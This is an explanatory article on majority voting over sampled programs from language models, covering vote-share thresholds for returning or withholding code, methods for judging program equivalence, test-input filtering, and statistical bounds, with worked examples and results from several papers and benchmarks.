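# Majority-vote thresholds for filtering wrong code from language models, and why they differ between benchmarks

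## Generated code, tests, and the choice to accept or withhold a program

Majority voting over generated code is a way to decide which program to use, if any, when a language model has made many attempts at the same programming task. A language model is a statistical system that has learned from large amounts of text and source code to extend a piece of text one small fragment, or token, at a time. Given a description such as "write a function that sorts a list", it produces a program. Someone can ask it for the same program a hundred times, run all the results on the same inputs and count how many behave alike. A common rule is to return the majority program if most of them do, and to return nothing if too few do.

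Such a rule is needed because a generated program comes with no proof that it works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give the example of checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. One generated program correctly compares every pair, while another compares only neighbours in the list. For example, given the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a distance of 0.5, the second program would find gaps of 4.0 and 3.9 and answer no, although the first and last numbers are only 0.1 apart. Both programs look competent, and the model's token probabilities were about as high for the wrong one as for the right one.

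Programmers normally catch mistakes like this with tests. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. But a complete set of tests seldom exists when someone wants the program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give the example of code completion in an editor, where the user supplies a prompt but no tests and wants to see one suggestion, not a hundred. A code generation system therefore needs a way to choose, without a complete set of tests, between returning a program and abstaining, which means returning nothing and leaving the task to a person or a more resource-intensive check.

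### Sampling and the pass rate

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A complete program drawn this way is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how much samples from the same prompt differ. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it makes that token less likely. By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token. Every sample would then be the same program, so a vote among them would be unanimous whether or not the program was correct.

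The best sampling temperature depends on how the samples will be used. With one of their Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.2 when a single sample had to succeed, and at 0.8 when at least one of 100 had to, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs. That variety also lowers agreement between samples, so the same level of agreement may not mean the same thing at different temperatures.

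Researchers measure how often a model is right with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that come with tests. The practice of hiding the tests comes from programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a contestant sees one or more worked examples in the problem statement, and a server then runs the submitted program on a much larger set of hidden tests. Benchmarks likewise use hidden tests to label programs as correct or wrong afterwards, and neither the model nor any filter may use those tests beforehand.

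The usual measure of a model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the hidden tests. If n samples exist for a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen samples all fail. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@1 is simply 3/10, while pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The gap between the two can be large in practice. On the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of tasks with one sample and 70.2% when any of 100 samples could count. Very often, then, a right program was somewhere in the pile, with nothing on it to mark it out.

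Hidden tests can also accept wrong programs. For each of several benchmarks, Li and colleagues took 50 tasks that one of their models had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program per task. About 30% of these programs were wrong on HumanEval, and 60% on APPS, a larger collection of contest-style problems. In nearly all the research on voting, "correct" means "passes the hidden tests", which is a somewhat weaker claim than actual correctness.

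### Ten tasks and one threshold

In this imaginary example, a model has produced 100 samples for each of ten tasks. Each task's samples run on the same inputs, and samples that give identical outputs on every input form a behaviour group. The vote share is the fraction of the 100 samples in the largest group, and any member of that group can serve as the majority program. The rule returns the majority program if the vote share is at least the threshold, which is 0.60 here.

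| Task | Vote share | Majority program on the hidden tests | Decision at threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | passes | return |
| 2 | 0.90 | passes | return |
| 3 | 0.85 | fails | return |
| 4 | 0.80 | passes | return |
| 5 | 0.70 | passes | return |
| 6 | 0.55 | passes | abstain |
| 7 | 0.45 | fails | abstain |
| 8 | 0.40 | passes | abstain |
| 9 | 0.30 | fails | abstain |
| 10 | 0.20 | fails | abstain |

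Six of the ten majority programs pass, so a rule that always returned a program would have a pass rate of 60%. With the threshold, the rule returns a program on five tasks, so coverage, the fraction of tasks on which it returns one, is 50%. One of those five programs is wrong, so accepted error, the fraction of returned programs that are wrong, is 20%.

Accepted error is easy to confuse with wrong returns as a fraction of all tasks, which is 1 in 10 in the table. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) reports both. Its summary gives the error rate of returned answers, but its comparison of models gives the percentage of all tasks on which a model returns a wrong program. In that comparison, at one threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4o returns wrong programs for 4.1% of a set of contest problems and correct programs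 for 36.9%. It therefore returns programs for 41% of the problems, and its accepted error is 4.1/41, or about 10%.

Two more measures treat right and wrong programs separately. The true acceptance rate is the fraction of correct programs that the rule accepts, which is 4 of 6 in the table, or 67%. The false acceptance rate is the fraction of wrong programs that it accepts, which is 1 of 4, or 25%. A user who has just received a program cares about accepted error. The two acceptance rates describe the filter itself, because they don't depend on how many programs are right or wrong.

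All of these numbers change with the threshold. At 0.90, the rule answers two tasks, both correctly, and withholds four correct programs. At 0.40, it accepts every correct program and answers eight tasks, two of them wrongly, so accepted error is 25% and the false acceptance rate is 50%. In task 3, 85 of 100 samples agree on a wrong program, and any threshold high enough to withhold it also withholds the correct programs for tasks 4 and 5.

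### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on vote thresholds comes from four collections of tasks, and they differ a good deal.

HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, has 164 Python tasks. Each gives the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model fills in the body. The tasks are about as hard as simple software interview questions. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because solutions to existing problems were already common in the public code that models train on. Each task has an average of 7.7 tests. HumanEval+ keeps the same tasks and adds stronger tests.

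*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. The team asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a one-sentence problem, a solution and three tests. They collected 974 tasks and held out 500 for testing. The median solution is five lines long. Some descriptions were vague (one was to find "the number of squares in a rectangle"), and the team hand-checked a cleaner set of 426 tasks. In the original experiments, the prompt included all three tests, so none were hidden from the model. Whether the tests count as hidden in later work depends on how researchers wrote their prompts. MBPP+, a version with more tests, has 378 tasks.

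LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each with the date of its contest, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, began with 511 problems and about 17 tests each. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests but LeetCode does not, so the team had a language model write programs that generate test inputs for the LeetCode problems. They left out problems that accept several right answers, which matters for voting because two correct programs could disagree on such a problem. A few remained, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe set aside 7 of the 219 problems they used.

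LiveCodeBench also keeps growing, so its name refers to quite different sets of problems. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the sixth release holds 1,055 problems. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) uses only the 131 of them from February to April 2025, which have a median of 40 private tests each. Of those 131, 61 (47%) are labelled "hard", compared with 24% of the original 511. Two results reported on LiveCodeBench may therefore be hardly comparable.

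BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming. Its 1,140 Python tasks use 139 libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as plotting, networking or encryption. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports 5.6 tests per task and about 99% branch coverage, meaning that the tests exercise nearly every fork in the code. Each task has a long, structured wording called Complete and a brief, conversational one called Instruct. According to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the benchmark's makers found that models scored 8.5% lower on average with the brief wording. The benchmark also has a hard subset of 148 tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) defines these as tasks that need more than two libraries, have longer solutions than average, and were solved less than half the time by the models the makers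 tried.

The same model can score very differently on these benchmarks. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured pass@1 for four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 71.3% of HumanEval+, 65.9% of MBPP+ and 8.2% of BigCodeBench. OpenCoder, the best of the four, passed 78.0% of HumanEval+ and 23.8% of BigCodeBench.

### How voting came to code

Voting over samples started with questions that have short answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for each question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while wrong ones lead to different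 answers. The method needed a fixed set of possible answers, but they noted that it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

Such a measure is available for programs because they can be run. AlphaCode, the contest-programming system of Li and colleagues, could draw millions of samples for a single problem but submit only ten. It first discarded every program that failed the problem's worked examples, about 99% of the samples, which could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then generated new inputs without correct outputs, and the system grouped programs whose outputs matched. Submitting one program from each group, starting with the largest, worked best. The team tentatively gave the same explanation as for school mathematics, that there are many ways to be wrong but correct programs behave alike.

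In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) ran all the sampled programs on one input per task and chose the single program whose result agreed with the most others. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, one randomly picked program was right 48.5% of the time, and the program chosen from 25 samples was right 63.6% of the time.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the model write whole tests, including the expected outputs. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, so they beat one program that passes four tests and scores 4. On HumanEval, this method raised one Codex model's result from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping the programs by their outputs and ranking the groups by size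 alone gave 55.1% with the same model. The method relies on an assumption stated in the paper, that two incorrect programs very rarely agree by chance.

In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem from a small Qwen3 model and chose among them with a vote that gives credit for partial agreement. This raised the pass rate from 30.8% to 41.2%. They also found that their models showed "substantive agreement even on incorrect solutions", which conflicts with CodeT's assumption that incorrect solutions rarely agree.

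### Picking a program and trusting it

All of these methods use the vote to pick a candidate, and they always return one. In the experiment by Launer and colleagues, at least one of the 64 samples was right on 48.9% of the problems. On the other 51.1%, all 64 samples were wrong, so any voting rule that must choose one will return a wrong program.

The same vote can also be used to decide whether to trust even the best candidate, and this is where a threshold applies. Picking a candidate depends only on the order of the groups within one task, so a group of 20 samples beats a group of 10 just as a group of 90 would. A threshold compares the winning group's share of the vote with the same fixed value on every task, so it is useful only if a share of, say, 0.6 is about equally good evidence of correctness on every task.

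Wang and colleagues had already found that, on GSM8K, the fraction of samples agreeing with the final answer correlated with accuracy. They suggested reading low agreement as a sign that the model "know[s] when it doesn't know", but they did not set a threshold for withholding answers. The usual scoring of code models gives no reason to set one, since pass@1 counts a withheld program as a failure.

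Ravuri and Amarasinghe use what they call a "universal threshold" for vote share. Their system returns a program from the largest behaviour group if that group's share of the vote is high enough, and otherwise abstains. Rathnasuriya and Yang also frame the choice as accepting or abstaining, but they do not assume that a universal threshold exists, because scores are distributed differently across models and measures. They mostly studied token probabilities rather than votes, so their work does not settle whether such a threshold exists for vote shares. It is still unclear what vote share is enough to return a program, and whether a threshold that works on one set of tasks also works on another.

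## How two programs are judged to agree

A vote share counts the samples that agree, so its accuracy depends on how agreement is judged. The easiest method is to compare the programs' text, but this can separate programs that behave the same and group programs that behave differently. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a task in which each passenger's record is a string of 15 characters. The 12th and 13th characters are the passenger's age, and the program must count the passengers over 60. Three programs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went through the records in slightly different ways, and all three were correct. Three programs from CodeGen, a Salesforce model, had the same text except for the character positions they read, which were different in each program and wrong in all three. The correct programs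 had less text in common than the wrong ones.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe note that changing a single character, such as "<" to "<=", can break a program. They add that counting each program text separately understates agreement. If a model gives a probability of 30% to each of two differently written programs that do the same thing, that behaviour has a probability of 60%.

Ideally, two programs would be judged to agree exactly when they are equivalent, meaning that they return the same output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write one program that runs P and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every P, whether it does. All the methods below therefore use a stand-in for equivalence.

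### Comparing programs without running them

CodeBLEU scores how similar two programs are by comparing their short runs of tokens, their syntax trees (which represent each program's grammatical structure) and the way values flow between variables. It can recognise that two programs are similar when they have the same structure but different variable names. However, changing ">" to ">=" alters only one small part of the tree, so the score may stay high even if the programs behave differently.

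Programs can also be compared by their embeddings. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, and programs with similar lists count as similar. Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that changing one character may barely affect the embedding, while two equivalent programs with different variable names and control flow may have very different embeddings.

To judge whether two text answers agree, researchers often use a language-inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. This works very badly on code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that such a model put nearly all programs in one group, regardless of what the programs did. They instead asked a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs would give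 the same outputs for all valid inputs.

Their experiment compared all four methods on programs from five OpenAI and Google models. For each task, they took one main program and ten further samples and scored the agreement between them. The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random correct program above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

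| How programs are compared | LiveCodeBench (Python) | MBPP tasks in Java | Database queries (SQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not supported |
| Code embeddings | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Language-inference groups | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Language model as judge | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

The judge did best overall, although on the Java tasks it was hardly better than CodeBLEU. When Bouchard and colleagues checked its groups by running the programs, more than 93% of the programs in a group belonged together. Its more common mistake was to separate programs that behaved the same way. This affected between 10% and 18% of programs for Python and may have affected as many as 45% for SQL. They recommend the judge when running the code is impractical, for instance because it needs a private database, and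 prefer execution where it is reliable.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution comes closest to checking real equivalence. A tool runs each program on a symbol that stands for any input, such as any age, instead of on a particular value. For each path through the code, it records the condition for taking that path, such as "age > 60" or "age ≤ 60", and what the program computes there. It can then search for an input on which two programs differ. If one program uses ">" and the other uses ">=", the search should lead directly to 60, which a few ordinary test inputs could easily miss.

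The number of paths can grow very quickly, so the search needs a time limit. Sharma and David used the tool CrossHair with a limit of ten seconds per pair of programs. If it found no difference in that time, they put the two programs in the same group. They measured how widely the samples for each task were spread across groups, and correlated this with the fraction of tests that the model's top program passed. A correlation of −1 would mean that more disagreement always went with proportionally fewer passed tests, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, the correlation was −0.56. The original version for text, which uses a language-inference model, gave −0.04, which was not statistically significant.

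Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that symbolic execution splits programs too finely, because two programs can take different steps and still return the same outputs. This would be true if the steps were compared strictly. But Sharma and David's time limit can have the opposite effect and group different programs together, because any pair too complicated to check in ten seconds counts as equivalent.

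### Running the programs on the same inputs

The remaining method is to run the programs and compare their outputs. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's version, a model writes the candidate programs and, in separate requests, a set of test inputs. The model doesn't have to supply the correct outputs, so it can't get them wrong. The system runs every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage. Each program's outputs, in order, form its output vector, so all programs in a behaviour group have the same vector.

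Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared five ways of grouping programs on LiveCodeBench: a language-inference model, embeddings, CodeBLEU, CrossHair and execution outputs. They sampled 12 programs per problem and grouped them by each method. For each grouping, they computed semantic entropy, a disagreement score that is zero when all the programs fall in one group and grows as they spread over more groups. They then correlated this score with the average fraction of hidden tests that the 12 programs passed.

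Comparing execution outputs tracked correctness best for all four models. Across a wider set of seven models, this method's correlation with correctness was between −0.60 and −0.74. CodeBLEU was weaker because it could detect structural differences but missed small changes that altered behaviour. The language-inference model, embeddings and symbolic execution were generally much weaker still. CrossHair, the symbolic execution tool, had up to 30 seconds here but often ran out of time on complex programs, which were then counted as equivalent. It also explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length, unless someone specified which inputs were allowed.

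The poor result for symbolic execution is a little surprising, since Sharma and David found a fairly strong correlation on the same benchmark with a shorter time limit, and no clear decline on harder problems. They used an older model and five samples per problem, which may explain some of the difference. The main reservation about execution outputs is that Wei and colleagues tested only contest problems, which suit the method well because they take plain inputs and have one right output. A program that draws a chart or calls a web service would be harder to compare this way.

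### Five programs and four inputs

Suppose the task is to count the ages in a list that are strictly greater than 60, where ages are whole numbers. A model has produced five programs, and the system runs them on four lists.

| Program | [70, 65] | [70, 40, 65] | [60, 61] | empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loops through the list and counts ages > 60 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B: keeps the ages > 60 and returns how many there are | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
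| C: counts ages >= 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D: counts ages >= 61 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E: counts ages > 60 but stops at the first age that is not | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and D have the same output vector, (2, 2, 1, 0), so they form a group of three. C and E are each alone. The largest group's vote share is 3/5, or 0.60, and all three of its programs are correct. D's text is closer to C's, which is wrong, than to A's, but this doesn't affect the grouping.

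Without the list [60, 61], C would give the same outputs as A, B and D, so the vote share would rise to 0.80 and the system might return C. With only the first and last lists, all five programs would agree and the vote share would be 1.00. Testing on too few inputs therefore groups wrong programs with right ones and inflates the vote share.

### The chance of missing a difference

If the inputs are random, it is easy to calculate how often this happens. Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction d of all inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − d, so m independent random inputs all miss it with probability

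(1 − d)^m.

| Fraction of inputs affected | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Ravuri and Amarasinghe, who give this formula, conclude that a few hundred random inputs are enough in practice, because most real bugs affect a sizeable share of inputs. The number needed depends on how the inputs are drawn. If each input were a single age drawn uniformly from 0 to 99, programs A and C would differ on only one input in 100, and 100 random inputs would miss the difference 37% of the time. It would take 299 inputs to bring that chance below 5%.

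The formula also doesn't strictly apply to their own system, because its inputs come from a language model and are not independent random draws. A model given the phrase "strictly greater than 60" may well test 60 itself, and that one input would be more useful than a hundred random ones. But models also tend to test the same ordinary cases repeatedly. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four current models had written for complex Java functions. Where it made sense to test an empty input, the tests did so only 38.8% of the time. The figure was 34.8% for null (a missing value) and 23.8% for negative numbers, but over 93% for true-or-false values.

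More inputs of the same kind add less and less. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, n inputs that tend to catch the same errors are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, then 100 inputs are worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of inputs is worth more than 10. A difference that affects a tenth of all inputs would then go unnoticed about 35% of the time, however many inputs the system ran. This is an approximation, but Ma and colleagues did see the same levelling-off when they tested wrong programs from programming contests on growing sets of random inputs. The share of wrong programs caught stopped rising well before it reached 100%.

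They also took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. On LiveCodeBench's inputs, all these faulty programs would have been in the same behaviour group as the correct ones.

When one model writes both the programs and the inputs, it may well overlook the same special case in the inputs that it overlooked in the programs. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this on AtCoder problems, where models' programs did much better on tests the models had written than on the official tests.

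### Invalid inputs and how to filter them

Adding unusual inputs can make correct programs disagree if the inputs are invalid, meaning that the task doesn't say what should happen. Suppose the system also runs the five programs on the list [60.5]. A and B return 1, while D returns 0, because 60.5 is greater than 60 but less than 61. All three are correct for whole-number ages, but D no longer agrees with A and B, so the vote share drops from 0.60 to 0.40. At a threshold of 0.60, the system would abstain on a task that the model had solved.

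Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, illustrate this with Fibonacci numbers. The task is to return the n-th number in the sequence, and the description doesn't mention negative n. One correct program checks for a negative n and raises an error. Another catches every error and returns 0. A third has no check and calls itself until it crashes. The three agree on all valid inputs, but an input of −1 puts each in its own group.

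To remove such inputs, Zhou and colleagues use the samples to check the tests, in two steps:

1. They discard any test on which more than a set fraction of the samples crash or fail.
2. For each remaining test, they group the samples by their output on that test alone and compute the semantic entropy of the groups. They then discard the tests with the highest entropy, but only those above a set limit, and never more than a set fraction of all tests.

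In the Fibonacci example, two of the three programs fail on −1, so the first step would discard that input at any limit below two thirds. The second step has a cap because samples can also disagree on a valid test when the model can't solve the problem. If the filter removed every test that caused disagreement, the samples would always seem to agree.

The cap does not remove this danger entirely. Of the five lists in the age example, [60, 61] produces the most varied outputs, but it is valid and exposes the error in C. The invalid list [60.5] causes less disagreement, since four of the five programs return 1. If the second step could discard one list, it would discard [60, 61]. A, B and C would then form the largest group, with a vote share of 0.60, even though one of them, C, is wrong.

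*HyClone* (2025), a system for finding pairs of programs that do the same thing, has a simpler filter. It discards inputs that cause a runtime error, has the model write replacements, and then scores the proportion of matching outputs. The filter would remove the −1 in the Fibonacci example but keep [60.5], which makes no program crash. It would also discard a valid input that crashes a faulty program, even though the crash is a sign of the fault.

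A filter can help or harm. Zhou and colleagues compared their rule with and without the filter on four models, using 64 programs and 64 tests per task. The rule abstained if the vote share was too low. They counted an abstention as right if the model was unlikely to solve the task, which they defined as a more than 20% chance that three samples would all be wrong. Precision is the percentage of abstentions that were right. F1 combines precision with recall, the percentage of tasks deserving abstention on which the rule abstained.

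| Model | HumanEval precision, without → with filter | HumanEval F1 | MBPP precision, without → with filter | MBPP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 60.5 → 72.0 | 68.1 → 69.9 | 62.0 → 66.4 | 66.3 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 44.4 → 73.3 | 49.2 → 53.9 | 40.0 → 48.9 | 45.6 → 47.4 |
| CodeLlama | 89.5 → 91.7 | 89.5 → 91.7 | 67.2 → 79.4 | 65.7 → 79.7 |
| WizardCoder | 48.0 → 61.4 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 63.0 → 69.2 | 62.5 → 63.1 |

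Precision rose in all eight cases, by 14 points on average on HumanEval and 8 on MBPP. Fewer of the withheld tasks were ones the model could solve, as expected if invalid inputs had been putting correct programs in different groups.

However, F1 often rose much less than precision, which suggests that recall fell. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, the figures imply that recall dropped from roughly 55% to 43%, so the rule with the filter failed to abstain on more tasks where it should have. The filter may have caused some of this by discarding valid tests that exposed wrong programs, although Zhou and colleagues also set the vote threshold separately with and without the filter. On balance, the filter seems worth having, particularly for someone who wants to avoid discarding correct code.

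### Giving credit for partial agreement

Another way to deal with a few bad inputs is to relax the requirement that outputs match on all of them. Launer and colleagues call strict grouping "brittle", because two good programs that differ on a single edge case count as simply different. Their method, Functional Majority Voting, first removes programs that crash or time out on any input. Each remaining program then gets one point for every input on which it agrees with another program:

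Two programs agree on an input if they give the same output for it. S(i) is the total number of agreements between program i and all other programs, across all inputs.

The method returns the program with the highest score. With the original four lists in the age example, A agrees with B and D on all four, with C on three and with E on two, so it scores 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13. B and D also score 13, C scores 11 and E scores 8. After the invalid list [60.5] is added, A and B lead with 16 points each, so the method still picks a correct program. However, the invalid list puts C, which is wrong, ahead of D, which is correct, by 14 points to 13.

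These scores do not translate directly into vote shares. With the original four lists, A has 13 of a possible 16 points, or 81%, although only 60% of the programs behave like it. E has 50%, although no other program behaves like it. Almost every program earns points on easy inputs, so a threshold of 0.60 on this score would be far more lenient than the same threshold on the vote share. Launer and colleagues use the score only to select a program, not to decide whether to abstain.

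Functional Majority Voting works well as a selection method. With 32 samples from the small Qwen3 model, its pass rate on LiveCodeBench was above 40%, nearly as high as with 64. On a version of the model that reasons at length before it answers, a single sample was right 37.7% of the time. Choosing the program whose embedding was most similar to the others raised this to 48.1%. GenCluster, which groups programs by their outputs and then has a language model judge a tournament between the groups, reached 52.7%. Functional Majority Voting did about as well as GenCluster or better across the models tested, without calling a judge.

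These results probably overstate what the method would achieve in ordinary use. Launer and colleagues ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, without the right outputs, to study the vote separately from the quality of the inputs. The same inputs later determined which programs counted as correct, so a wrong program could never match a correct one on every input, as C did in the age example without [60, 61]. Someone with a new task would have to rely on model-written inputs. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from partial credit, because the comparison did not include a plain vote with strict groups. Partial credit should matter most when some inputs are invalid, and this experiment presumably had few if any of those.

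## The vote share and the threshold rule

Once the samples are in behaviour groups, deciding whether to return a program is a matter of counting. Ravuri and Amarasinghe call their version of the rule functional clustering. The user chooses the number of programs to sample (n), the number of test inputs (m) and the threshold (t). The system then works in four steps:

1. Ask the model for n programs, in separate requests.
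2. Ask a model for m test inputs.
3. Run every program on every input, group the programs by output vector and find the largest group.
4. If that group has at least t × n programs, return any one of them. Otherwise, abstain.

The vote share is the size of the largest group divided by n. Zhou and colleagues score each program by the fraction of samples it agrees with, including itself. For a program in the largest group, this score equals the vote share.

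The denominator n includes programs that crash. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) treats a crash as an outcome like any other, labelled by its type of error. Suppose 40 of 100 programs crash in various ways and 45 of the other 60 agree. The vote share is 0.45, but it would be 0.75 if the system threw out the crashed programs before counting. A threshold of 0.60 would reject the majority answer in the first case and accept it in the second.

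At most one group of programs can reach a threshold above 0.5. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) distinguish plurality voting from majority voting in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. Plurality voting picks the most common behaviour, however rare it is, while majority voting requires a share of at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.35 lies between the two and would let the system return a program from a group with 40% of the samples even if a rival group had 38%.

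### How far luck can move the share

The vote share estimates the group's true share, C, which is the probability that a new sample would behave like the programs in the group. Another n samples for the same task would probably give a slightly different estimate.

Suppose that C is 0.4 and t is 0.6. With unlimited samples the rule would abstain, but with ten samples, six or more could land in the group by luck. If the samples are independent, the chance of this is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

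P(share ≥ t) = the sum, for k from ⌈tn⌉ to n, of (n choose k) · C^k · (1 − C)^(n − k),

where ⌈tn⌉ is t × n rounded up. For n = 10, the terms for six to ten samples are 11.1%, 4.2%, 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.01%, which add up to about 17%.

There is also a simple upper limit on this chance, known as a Chernoff bound:

P(share ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n · D(t, C)), where D(t, C) = t ln(t/C) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − C)).

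D is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when t and C are equal and grows as they move apart. For t = 0.6 and C = 0.4, D is 0.081, so the bound is 0.44 for ten samples and 0.0003 for 100. Doubling n squares the bound, so the risk falls quickly as n grows. The bound is loose, since the exact chance for 100 samples is about 0.00004.

Ravuri (2025) proves the bound in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, a thesis on the same system. With these numbers, the argument works as follows. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2.25 whenever a sample lands in the group. (Other multipliers also work, but this one gives the tightest bound here.) Each sample has a 40% chance of landing in the group, and otherwise the score stays the same, so each sample multiplies the average score by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.5. After ten samples,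 the average is 1.5^10, or about 58. Any run with at least six samples in the group has a score of at least 2.25^6, or about 130. Such runs can make up at most 58/130 of all runs, or about 44%, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 58.

The table gives the exact chance that a group reaches a threshold of 0.60.

| True share of the group | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
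| 0.40 | 17% | 0.004% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 97% | practically 100% |

When the true share is close to the threshold, the outcome still depends a good deal on chance, even with 100 samples. To bring the bound down to 1%, the system would need 57 samples if the true share were 0.40, 229 if it were 0.50 and about 900 if it were 0.55. Halving the gap between the true share and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

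Ravuri and Amarasinghe give an example with 100 samples and a true share 0.2 below the threshold. They put D at about 0.14, which makes the bound roughly one in a million. But D depends on where the gap lies as well as how wide it is. A gap of 0.2 gives a D of about 0.14 only if the threshold is near 0.32 or near 0.95. For t = 0.5 and C = 0.3, D is 0.087 and the bound is 0.00016, about 200 times as high. With 100 samples the difference hardly matters, because both risks are tiny. With 30 samples, though, the bound would be about 7% instead of 1.5%.

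### Repeating a behaviour and getting it right

This arithmetic concerns only how often the model repeats a behaviour. Ravuri and Amarasinghe use "false acceptance" for the event that the bound limits, which is accepting a group whose true share is below the threshold. The false acceptance rate used so far is instead the fraction of wrong programs that the rule accepts, and the bound does not limit it.

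Suppose the correct behaviour has a true share of 0.40 on one task, and a wrong behaviour has a true share of 0.80 on another. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.60, the rule returns the correct program on the first task 17% of the time and the wrong program on the second 97% of the time. With 100 samples, these rates are close to 0% and 100%. The extra samples reduce the sampling error but leave the user worse off on both tasks.

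*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) proves a general version of this for plurality voting. As samples are added, the vote's chance of error shrinks exponentially if the correct answer is the model's most common one, and approaches 1 exponentially fast if a wrong answer is the most common.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems but won the vote on only 45%, and the vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples. Voting on code can fail in the same way. Ravuri and Amarasinghe inspected the four wrong programs that passed their threshold on HumanEval and found that all four came from a misunderstanding of the task, which further samples would presumably repeat.

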